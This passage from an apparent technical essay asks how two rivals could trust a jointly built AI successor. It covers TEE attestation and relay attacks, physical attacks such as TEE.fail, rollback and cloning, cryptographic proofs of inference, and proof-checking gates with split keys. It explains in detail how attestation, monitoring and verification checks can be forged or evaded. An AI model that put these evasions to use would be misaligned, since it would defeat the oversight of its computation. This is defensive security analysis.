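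However, the hidden machine may be in B's basement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. For example, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, says that anyone can start the same firmware on a suitable computer at home and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

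A and B can prevent this if they recorded the chip's key while assembling the machine. *SGXIO* (2017) also recommends knowing the chip in advance as a defence against cuckoo attacks, and Sakurai's system applies the idea to a company with many machines. The company signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works even if B has stolen a signing key from another chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the other chip's number.

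If the successor consists of several protected programs, A also needs to know that they run on the same machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks this with a secret key that two programs on the same processor can each derive from it. One program encrypts A's nonce and the other has to decrypt it, which fails if B has relayed the request to a different machine.

Another defense is to time the reply, since a relay adds a delay. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that proposed this.

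Timing is a weak check here because a TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to sign a report, according to figures that Sakurai cites, while signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signing time varies by 5 milliseconds between reports, a machine 500 kilometres away could answer within the normal range. B could also give the hidden machine a faster chip. Timing would work much better with hardware that answers a challenge almost instantly.

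It is also not enough for A to plug its own computer into the machine. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) explains that malicious software on the machine can receive the challenge through the cable and forward it to the hidden machine. The cable helps only if the chip can confirm that a challenge arrived through its own port. An honest chip in the hidden machine would then reject the challenge, because A hasn't plugged anything into that machine.

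### Who vouches for the location

Rezabek and colleagues' system links the processor's report to a second report from a TPM that the data centre's owner has certified, and checks that both come from the same physical machine. They treat the owner as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because they argue that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering than it could gain. That is plausible when the machine holds a bank's records, but if the machine is about to hold everything A and B own, B could offer the owner a share worth more than its whole business.

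*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from Intel, proposes a simpler statement of ownership, which is a signed declaration that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's tool makes the declaration valid for five years by default, although the draft advises shorter periods because the scheme has no built-in way to withdraw a declaration early. The machine could therefore change owners while the old declaration was still valid. A declaration that B owns the machine would also not reassure A, so the parties would need a neutral owner.

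The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes, comes closer to what rivals need. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person before registering it, and each addition requires a majority vote, so B would have to deceive or corrupt several organisations instead of one. A would still do better to keep its own guard beside the machine from assembly until the transfer, because A cannot learn from any certificate what happened in the room that morning.

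### When the owner has the machine in its hands

A guard matters because physical access can defeat the chip's protection. In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three successful attacks on servers they could physically reach. The costs below come from The Hacker News (2025) and the Ritual author's post.

| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers achieved | Equipment cost |
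|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX | Read and changed protected memory | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Extracted a signing key and forged reports | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged Intel reports and extracted secrets from AMD's protected memory | About $1,000 |

TEE.fail is the most serious attack for A and B because it works on recent server processors. According to the Ritual author, the attack took the researchers about 15 minutes. They forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level. B could just as easily insert the correct measurements, and then the register would read 179 and A would find nothing wrong.

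The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that attestation relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. The GPU's report may be genuine, but A depends on the program in the virtual machine to confirm that the report comes from the GPU it is using, and B can now tamper with that program.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical capabilities, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigations. These statements contradict a vendor's claim, repeated in RAND's guide, that hardware enclaves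 are "tamper-proof against physical access".

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who worry about a cloud company's software and staff but expect it to guard its buildings. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But the manufacturers' position doesn't help A if B owns the building.

Intel says an integrity feature on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't claim this for WireTap or TEE.fail. A thorough fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Sakurai considers waiting for one unrealistic as of 2026.

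Later disclosures make AMD's chips look weaker still:

- In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD considered this outside its threat model too, but had released fixes anyway.
- Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. It needs no physical access and worked every time.
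- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives a chip's signing keys for different firmware versions from this secret, so a thief could sign a report claiming that an insecure chip had the latest fixes.

The Milan result means that A cannot rely on its check for known firmware vulnerabilities, because A learns the firmware version from the report itself. A and B should therefore avoid Milan processors.

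Arms-control agreements for AI face a similar problem, because a state could tamper with chips on its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks for secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can disable it without leaving traces. Unless the hardware were fully tamper-proof, inspectors would have to visit at random to look for those traces. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip and a processor that checks how the owner uses it. Rivals cannot yet rely on such hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that even ordinary TEEs on AI chips need more research and development before they can support treaty verification.

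Random visits would suit a treaty that lasts for decades better than they would suit a single handover. If B needs only 15 minutes alone with the machine, A has to watch it continuously. B may also have had the processor before assembly and extracted its key then, in which case guarding the machine afterwards would not help, however well A did it. Sakurai excludes this case but suggests resetting the platform information when an organisation installs a machine. On Intel processors, according to the Ritual author, a factory reset also generates a new platform identity, so old endorsements stop working. A and B should buy a processor that neither could have predicted, reset it in each other's presence, and only then record its identity.

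### After the machine has reported

A's evidence can become outdated as soon as the machine signs the report. A bug in the successor's program could let B take control of it, as described earlier, and so could a flaw in the processor. In either case, the register would still read 179. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a processor flaw, since mitigated, that could let a malicious host corrupt a protected virtual machine while it ran.

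A could ask the machine to measure its memory again at random times that A keeps secret. If the times were predictable, malicious software could delete itself just before each measurement, as *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) points out. It would also help to limit what can enter the machine after loading. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts and other material that can't execute as code. This protects a language model less than it protects ordinary software, because a prompt can change what the model does without containing any code.

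**Rollback** means returning a system to an earlier version or state. If B installs an old version of the successor's program, the measurement won't match the reference value, so A will notice. Restoring the agreed program's old memory is harder to detect. Suppose the successor decides on Tuesday to close one of B's factories. B cuts the power, restores the memory saved on Monday and restarts the machine. The program is still the agreed one and the register still ends at 179, but the successor has no record of its decision. B can repeat this, giving the successor slightly different information each time, until it decides to keep the factory open.

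The usual defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. Whenever the successor saves its memory, it increases the counter and stores the new number with the saved copy. If Monday's copy is numbered 57 and the counter is at 58, the successor refuses to load that copy. The counter also has to withstand attacks by B, and *Hello Again* (2026) found weaknesses in how both Intel and AMD use such counters to prevent rollback. The attack on AMD's design worked even when the memory chip holding the counter had no flaw. The demonstration used a laptop, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a server, but A shouldn't assume that a counter is safe just because it is in hardware.

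B could also run two copies of the successor from one saved state. Each would run the agreed program, pass the same checks and consider itself the rightful owner of the same resources. One could promise a factory to an outside buyer while the other borrowed against it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that AI governance needs guarantees of state continuity and against cloning, partly to prevent people from secretly copying models.

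*SinClave* (2023) addresses a related attack, in which an adversary obtains a user's secrets through an enclave that the user trusts. It proposes the singleton enclave, which lets the verifier insist on one particular instance of a program. A and B can apply the same idea by having the successor generate a new key pair each time it starts from the agreed files. They record one public key and transfer everything to that key alone. A second copy started from the same files would have a different key and receive nothing.

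B could still copy the successor's state after the transfer, including its private key, if B can break the machine's protection. To expose the copying, the successor could number its orders, and the banks and other outsiders that carry them out could reject any number they had already seen. Two copies would soon issue different orders with the same number, and a successor that B had rolled back would repeat old numbers. The banks would have to keep the count where B couldn't change it, and they could detect the duplication only when a copy tried to act through them.

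### Whoever holds the signing keys

Even if A guards the machine, it still has to trust the company that made the processor. Whoever controls the manufacturer's root key could generate a key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip and use it to sign any report.

Recording the chip's ID number wouldn't stop this, because the forger could put the same number on the false certificate. Recording the chip's public key is safer, since the forger would need the matching private key. Sakurai prefers ID numbers because signing keys change with every security update, which would be a nuisance for a company with thousands of machines. A and B have one machine and one handover, so they can record both the ID number and the public key, and repeat the procedure after an update.

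The manufacturer may have the private key too. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that it derives from a seed held by its own key service, so AMD could produce that key itself. The Ritual author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root key material for every processor, but calls this speculative. The author also worries that the US government could obtain this material with a national security letter, which is a secret demand for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, but US law limits them to certain kinds of records, so this route is doubtful. Someone could also obtain the material through theft, bribery or a different legal order, and A would have no way to notice.

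The manufacturer is a much smaller worry for an ordinary cloud customer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. This works well when the chipmaker has no interest in the customer's data, since it would be foolish to risk its business for one customer's records.

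To see why this reasoning fails between rivals, let G be what the manufacturer would gain by cheating, p the chance that someone exposes it, and V what it would then lose. If it cares only about money, it stays honest when

G < pV.

For an ordinary customer, G is small and V is the manufacturer's reputation with everyone who buys its chips. For A and B, G could be a share of everything they both own. Exposure is also less likely, because the victim may have no resources left to investigate. V could also fall to zero if the successor became powerful enough to protect the manufacturer from the consequences.

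B might not have to pay, because it could own shares in the manufacturer, employ someone who works there, or have the backing of a government with power over the company. A and B therefore need to agree on a manufacturer that neither can influence. If they use NVIDIA GPUs, they also need to trust NVIDIA. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that outsiders struggle to analyse NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing system because it is proprietary and has few detailed published specifications.

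### A root of trust without a manufacturer's secret

In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo proposed a method that does not rely on the manufacturer's keys. It is meant to let a verifier next to a computer establish that the computer's memory contains exactly what the verifier put there, even if malicious software controlled the computer beforehand. The method uses no secret inside the device and no special security chip, and it assumes no limit on how much computing power the attacker has when planning the attack.

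The method exploits the fact that a computer has only so much memory and can do only so much in a given time:

1. The verifier fills all of the device's memory and registers with chosen contents, including a small test program.
2. It sends random numbers that nobody could have predicted.
3. The device uses them to compute a result that depends on every word in its memory.
4. The verifier checks the result and the exact time it took.

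The calculation is a polynomial. In a simplified version, the words in memory are v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, the verifier picks a random number x, and the device computes

v₀ + v₁x + v₂x² + … + vₙxⁿ,

keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. Suppose the memory should contain 3, 1 and 4, the prime is 101, and x is 5. The sum is 3 + 5 + 100 = 108, so the right answer is 7. If malicious software has replaced the 1 with a 2, the sum is 113 and the answer is 12.

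To answer 7, the malicious software would need the original 1. It has no room to store that value because the verifier's contents fill the memory, and recomputing it would take extra time. The real polynomial mixes additional random numbers into each word, which makes shortcuts harder. Gligor and Woo proved that, on a mathematical model of an ordinary processor, an attacker has only a very small probability of getting the right answer with less memory or time than the honest program uses.

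Within its model, the proof answers one objection to the puzzles proposed in the source-code thread, that B might know a faster algorithm. It doesn't answer the other, that B might hide some capacity. If the device has more memory than its specification lists, the malicious software can store the original words there, and if the processor is faster than specified, the software can do the extra work without missing the deadline.

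A device could also defeat the test with another relay attack, using a hidden radio to send the random numbers to a second computer that calculates the answer. The verifier therefore has to be close by, cut off the device's other connections and measure time precisely. These conditions suit joint construction, where A and B are both in the room with the machine and can each run the test with their own random numbers.

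*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) applies polynomials of this kind to ordinary ARM hardware. Its prototype checks that a device has returned to one of a few trusted snapshots of its memory. In tests against single-instruction malware, it detected almost every infection and raised very few false alarms. The paper calls its method "unconditional", meaning that it needs no stored secrets or special hardware, but the method still relies on facts about the device.

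Nobody appears to have demonstrated the method on anything like the successor's machine. A server with eight GPUs has thousands of small processing units and many separate memories, including those in its disk and network controllers. The verifier would have to fill all of these memories, and would need a proof that no other way of dividing the work could beat the honest program. After a successful test, A would still have to load the successor while the machine was isolated, and then keep B away from it. The test removes the need to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, but A has to be sure that the chips contain no hidden memory or transmitter.

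## Checking the computation instead of trusting the machine

All the evidence so far has been about the machine, so A has had to trust at least some of the machine's chips. A could check the machine's responses instead. A and B both have the successor's weights, which determine how it should respond to any input. If A can confirm that a response follows from those weights, it doesn't matter which machine produced the response or whether anyone tampered with that machine.

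A could confirm this by rerunning the successor on its own computer and comparing the results. But that would double the computation, and A would need a computer as powerful as the successor's, built from chips A trusts. Researchers have developed checks that take less computation, mostly for customers who suspect an AI company of serving a worse model than the one they paid for.

### Proving that an output is correct

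A **succinct proof** is a file that shows that somebody carried out a long computation correctly, and that takes much less work to check than the computation itself. If it reveals nothing else, such as the weights, it is also a **zero-knowledge proof**. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves almost exactly what A wants to know, which is that a model with certain weights produced a certain text from a certain prompt. It works in four steps:

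1. **Commit to the weights.** The machine uses an error-correcting code to stretch the weights into a longer file, and publishes a Merkle root of that file. Two different sets of weights give long files that differ in more than half their entries, so a few random samples will tell them apart. A and B can each compute the root from their own copies.
2. **Write the computation as equations.** Additions and multiplications are equations already. For steps like rounding, the machine shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.
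3. **Prove the equations.** The machine reduces billions of equations to a few claims about randomly chosen points.
4. **Check the proof.** A checks those claims against the prompt, the output and the root.

The third step relies on a method called **sumcheck**, which lets A check an enormous sum without adding it up. Here is a tiny example. Let g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy. The machine claims that g adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6.)

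- The machine adds up the cases for y and sends what is left, a formula in x: 5x + 3. A tries 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
- A picks a random value for x, say 7. The formula gives 38, so the machine now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 38.
- The machine sends g(7, y) as a formula in y: 14 + 10y. A tries 0 and 1 and gets 14 + 24 = 38.
- A picks a random value for y, say 4. The formula gives 54. A works out g(7, 4) for itself and also gets 54.

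Suppose the machine had claimed 12 instead. It would have had to start with a false formula, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. At x = 7 that formula gives 45 instead of the true value, 38, so the machine would be committed to another false claim, which A's own calculation at the end would expose. The error goes undetected only if A picks a number where a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different formulas of this kind agree at one number at most, and A picks from a vast range.

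Sumcheck saves no work on a sum of four terms, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a language model, g contains the weights, and A needs the value of g at a single random point. The machine supplies that value and supports it by revealing a few random entries of the long file, with the hashes that link them to the root. A starts from the output and reduces each claim about one layer of the model to a claim about the layer before, until it reaches the prompt.

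If A is present, it can choose the random numbers itself. Otherwise the machine must derive them from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which stops it from choosing convenient ones. Sable uses hashes, so anyone can check the proof later.

Sable also calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion, because small numbers make the proof faster. This could allow cheating, because an equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the numbers themselves. For example, 5 and 106 leave the same remainder after division by 101. Solberg had to show that no value in the computation could grow large enough to allow such a false equation.

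### A successor made of whole numbers

These proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable proves the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the floating-point original. The two versions sometimes disagree. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the whole-number version picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

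A company that has already advertised the original model would have to explain the difference to its customers. A and B can avoid this problem by making the whole-number version the agreed design and auditing that version. They would also get determinism with almost no extra work, because adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order on any chip.

Proofs have become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM proved one run of a 13-billion-weight model in just under 15 minutes. The zkLLM figures below are for a smaller model and come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg.

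| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

FlashProve handles by far the largest model, although Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove the computation on a text as its own serving program takes to run it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Proving can still cost very little. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

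A and B should check exactly what each system proves. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and it still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. If the successor wrote "Sell the factory unless the buyer is B", B could cut the reply to "Sell the factory" and it would still pass. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

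Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. This is Sable's main drawback, but it matters less to A and B than to most users because they both already have the weights. The proofs also leak a little about the successor's private inputs, so the parties should limit who sees the proofs.

A also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve proves in Lean that its protocol is sound, but only tests the programs that implement it. A doesn't need to trust the machine's program for making proofs, because a bug there should only produce proofs that fail the check. The checking program is much smaller, and A could write its own.

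### Proving only a sample

Song tries to avoid both the whole-number version of the model and most of the work of proving the computation. The company runs its usual floating-point model and commits to a record of the computation. It then proves only a random sample of the steps, allowing a margin for rounding in each. As with AFTune's spot checks of training, the chance of detecting cheating grows with the number of samples and the amount of incorrect computation.

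The company makes the proof by itself, so it can discard any proof that would expose it and try again with a new sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the overall chance of successful cheating to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. When half the computation is bad, meeting that limit takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. A could use far fewer samples if it chose them itself after the machine had committed to its record.

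With Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the words in every reply, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples. Song chose the defaults to catch companies that cut costs by swapping in a cheaper model, which would make nearly the whole computation bad, but B would need to change only one word, from "refuse" to "approve".

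### Running some of the outputs again

A can check outputs without proofs by rerunning the computation on trusted hardware. This is faster than generating the outputs, because the checker already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. If the successor is deterministic, A can compare the results bit by bit. *EigenAI* (2026) uses this approach, accepting results by default but letting others challenge them and have them rerun. Without determinism, A has to decide how much difference to attribute to rounding.

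Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, used experiments to set a limit on how much a recomputed result may differ from the original. Every 32 tokens, their system records the 128 largest numbers that the model's last layer produces, since rounding disturbs large numbers least. The checker recomputes them and counts how many differ in their exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude.

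| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on different GPUs or with different software | 28 at most |
| The right model with a secretly altered system prompt | 67 at least |
| A different model | 125 at least |

Ong and colleagues set TOPLOC's limit at 38. In their tests it had no false alarms and missed nothing, but they chose the limit after seeing the error figures. They also expect it to have trouble detecting small changes to the prompt and slight further training. *TensorCommitments* (2026) introduces a rival method and reports that, in its own comparison, TOPLOC detected 82.59 per cent of attacks and the new method detected 96.02 per cent.

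TOPLOC has a more serious gap if B is the opponent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that records like TOPLOC's show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. B could write "Transfer everything to B", run it through the genuine successor, and submit the genuine record that results.

DiFR fixes this by giving the machine and the checker the same random seed. A language model gives each possible next token a score. A common way to pick one is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. Suppose "approve" scores 5.0 and "refuse" scores 4.6, and the seed gives them random additions of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the successor should output "refuse". If the machine reports "approve" instead, DiFR gives that token a score of 0.2, the gap between the two totals.

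A small gap may come from ordinary rounding, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines known to be running the model as claimed. More than 98 per cent of tokens usually match exactly. With false alarms capped at 1 per cent, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler rounding of the model's working memory usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

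DiFR also tests a simulated bug that, for 1 per cent of tokens, chooses at random between the two most likely candidates. This is close to what B would do to nudge the successor's decisions. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mixture of honest machines, DiFR's standard score couldn't reliably detect the bug. It could reliably detect it when the checker used the same hardware and software as the machine being checked. Combining the scores differently also helped. A and B should therefore buy identical machines for running and checking.

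Karvonen and colleagues also had to judge which machines to count as honest. Nobody had tampered with one popular program, but it differed from the others by about as much as a model with rounded working memory did. They left it out of their main comparison.

### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose B alters a share q of the successor's answers, and A picks n answers at random and reruns them exactly. The chance that A catches at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

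| Share altered | 30 answers checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 per cent | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 3% | 26% | 95% |

False alarms make it harder for A to show that B has altered answers. Suppose B alters 1 per cent of the answers, and A's check catches 90 per cent of altered answers but also flags 1 per cent of unaltered ones. In 300 answers, A should expect about six alarms. If B altered nothing, A should still expect about three, and would see six or more about 8 per cent of the time. A couldn't accuse B on that evidence, and would need an exact rerun to determine whether each flagged answer had been altered.

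The machine has to commit itself before A reveals the checks, as in AFTune, which Jin and colleagues also designed to audit a model's answers. Otherwise, the machine could use the right model for the checks and another for everything else, as *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) notes.

Even then, random checks are a poor defence against B, which may need to alter only the answer that gives it the factory. If A checks 300 of 10,000 answers, it has a 3 per cent chance of checking that one. A and B should check every answer that transfers anything valuable before the transfer happens.

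### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A's own computer could be compromised too, because only a few factories make the fastest chips and A may not trust any of them. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to use an untrusted chip safely. An advanced factory makes a fast chip, which does the computation and proves each result. A factory that the buyer trusts, even if its technology is decades old, makes a slower chip that checks the proofs.

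The slow chip questions the fast one layer by layer, using sumcheck. For a computation with d layers of G operations each and y outputs, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than

(log y + 5d log G) / p,

where p is the prime number that the chips calculate with and the logarithms are to base 2. With 20 layers of about a million operations, about a thousand outputs and a prime near 2⁶¹, this is less than one in a thousand trillion. The bound holds however much computing power the cheat has, which is reassuring when the opponent may be a very capable AI. It does require the slow chip's questions to be unpredictable.

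Proving a computation gives the fast chip a lot of extra work. Wahby and colleagues reported that, in earlier systems, the proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually over 10 million times as much. The idea can still be worthwhile because old chips are so much worse. India's factories were then 25 years behind the best, and their chips were about 100 million times worse when measured by area multiplied by energy use.

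The design, called Zebra, was two to three times better than doing everything on the trusted chip for one kind of mathematical transform, and about twice as good for a calculation used in cryptography. These gains required a technology gap of more than a decade and a computation with at least tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Comparisons and other operations that don't fit this form could cancel the advantage. The operator also needed repeated deliveries of hard drives full of precomputed data.

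Zebra was not designed for language models, but newer proofs suit the same arrangement. A modern processor core can check Sable's proof for Qwen2.5-32B in 19 seconds, so a trusted chip a hundred times slower would need about half an hour, if it had enough memory. The checker doesn't have to store the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a client use Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes.

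A and B can each make their own checking chip in a place they trust, and they can require both chips to accept a result. That way they don't have to agree on a factory. Letting each party choose its own compiler for double-compiling has the same advantage.

### What else the machine might be doing

Proofs, reruns and checking chips examine only the answers presented for checking, so they cannot detect anything else the machine does. Even if every answer comes with a valid proof, the machine could still be sending A's passwords to B, running a second agent on the spare GPUs, or sending the bank an order that B wrote and the successor never processed.

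Song states that a proof shows the company has a record of a correct computation, but does not show what each GPU ran. A proof of execution links a result to a particular device, but A then has to trust that device again.

Wahby and colleagues addressed part of this problem by wiring the fast chip so that it can communicate only with the slow one, because nobody should act on an unchecked output. They note that this might require separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding. The slow chip may also need a kill switch in case the fast chip gives wrong answers or stops responding.

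### A gate that requires proof

A and B could extend this idea from chips to everything they own. Instead of giving the successor's machine the keys to their bank accounts, they could give them to a gate, a small device that signs an order only if it comes with a valid proof. To avoid sharing one device, A and B can each build a gate and split the signing key between them, so that neither gate can sign alone. A transfer would then go like this:

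1. The gates send the machine the latest messages and a random seed.
2. The successor decides what to do, and the machine proves that the agreed weights, prompt and memory led to that decision.
3. Each gate checks the proof against the agreed root, and checks that the successor started from the memory recorded after its last decision.
4. If both gates accept, they sign the order, send it to the bank and record a hash of the new memory.

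B could then control the machine completely and still not be able to forge an order. Restoring an old copy of the successor wouldn't help B either, because its memory would no longer match the gates' record. If B ran two copies, only one could make the next decision. But the machine would have to prove everything that changed the successor's memory, including work that led to no order, because memory affects later decisions.

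The delay seems acceptable for large transactions. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 398 seconds on one GPU, so a model of that size could think at length about selling a factory and have its proof within seven minutes. A much larger successor would take longer or need more GPUs. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. These delays could still be too long when the successor has to stop a theft in progress.

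This works best for resources that nobody can use without a signature, such as money in a bank. It works less well for a data centre, because whoever controls the building can run other programs on its computers without going through a gate. If the successor has to read passwords, the machine could leak them, so the gates should hold the passwords and log in on the successor's behalf.

### Where the gate needs trust

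A has to trust its own gate's chip, its checking program, its source of random numbers and the part of the key it holds. It also has to trust the rule that turns the successor's text into an order, because a careless rule might turn "Do not pay B 500" into an order to pay. All of this is much smaller than a server with eight GPUs and can run on old, slow chips. A must also trust the mathematics of the proof system and its hash function. The bank must refuse orders that lack the joint signature.

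A doesn't have to trust B's gate, because B can't sign anything with half a key. But B can switch its gate off and freeze everything until it gets a concession, which is the same hold-up that signed updates would allow. Splitting the key among five gates and requiring any three to sign would prevent this if B controlled no more than two. The parties would then need other people to run some of the gates, and B could try to bribe them.

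Dai's procedure, in which A and B shut down after the transfer, makes this worse. Someone still has to guard A's gate once A is gone. If B takes the gate and extracts the half of the key stored there, B can sign anything. A could leave a guard behind, or build the gate to erase its key when anyone opens it, but A would then depend on that guard or mechanism for as long as the successor owned anything.

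B could also lie to the successor without tampering with the gates. Suppose B sends a forged report that a factory has burned down, and the successor sensibly sells the site to B for almost nothing. The agreed weights did produce that decision from that input, so the proof is valid and both gates sign. For the same reason, Song's guarantee does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

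The gates can reject messages without a valid signature from a known source, such as the bank or the factory's own sensors. B would then have to deceive or bribe the source to get a false message through. B could still hold back a genuine message, such as a better offer from another buyer, and let the successor decide without it. If each source numbered its messages, the gates could detect a missing one and wait for it.

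B might also repeat a question until it happened to get an answer it liked. Sable derives the successor's random choices from a number that the client supplies, so the machine can't pick them. The gates would have to give each question one number and accept only one answer. B could still reword the question slightly and ask again, so the gates should also decide which questions reach the successor, using a rule that A and B include in the agreed design.

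## Checking that the chips are the chips that were designed

The gates still run on chips, and an altered chip in A's gate could sign B's orders without any proof, however carefully A wrote the program. The successor's machine depends on its chips even more, because they keep the signing keys, record the measurements and protect the memory. A **hardware trojan** is a hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture that alters what the chip does. No software update can remove one, and Thompson's warning that bugs get harder to detect at lower levels applies most strongly to chips.

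### Where an attacker can change a chip

Engineers describe a chip in a programming language for hardware. Design software turns this source code into a layout, a set of files that give the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, explain that most design companies then send the layout to another company's factory, because a modern factory costs far too much for one of them to build. The factory turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build the chip on a slice of silicon, layer by layer. The finished chip goes into a package, and the package goes onto a circuit board. B could interfere at any point:

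| Stage | What B could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Hide an extra function in the source code, perhaps in a block from an outside supplier | Both parties read and test the source |
| Design software | Alter the circuit while producing the layout | Independent software that compares the layout with the source |
| Factory | Edit the layout or masks, or change how the factory treats the silicon | Microscope images of sample chips |
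| Packaging | Put in a different chip, or a second one | X-ray or infrared images |
| Shipping | Swap the package for a doctored one | Guards, seals, photographs of unique marks |
| Board | Add a part that reads or changes signals between chips | Comparing the board with its own design |

A cannot learn anything about the first two stages by comparing a chip with its layout, because a trojan in the layout will also be in the chip, and the two will match. Dorschel and colleagues leave those stages out of their study.

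Design software resembles a compiler, so A and B could double-compile it if they had its source code, but the leading packages are proprietary. They could instead use an equivalence checker, a program that proves that two descriptions of a circuit are logically equivalent. Chip designers routinely use these checkers to catch mistakes. A and B could each write their own checker and accept only a layout that passes both.

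Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment during shipping, adding surveillance implants and sending it on to customers.

### Trojans that leave little to see

In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter a chip without touching its visible wiring. They changed only the doping, the traces of other elements that a factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts. In a design based on Intel's random-number generator, this could make the output much easier to guess while the circuit still passed its built-in self-test. A similar trojan in A's gate could let B guess A's half of the signing key.

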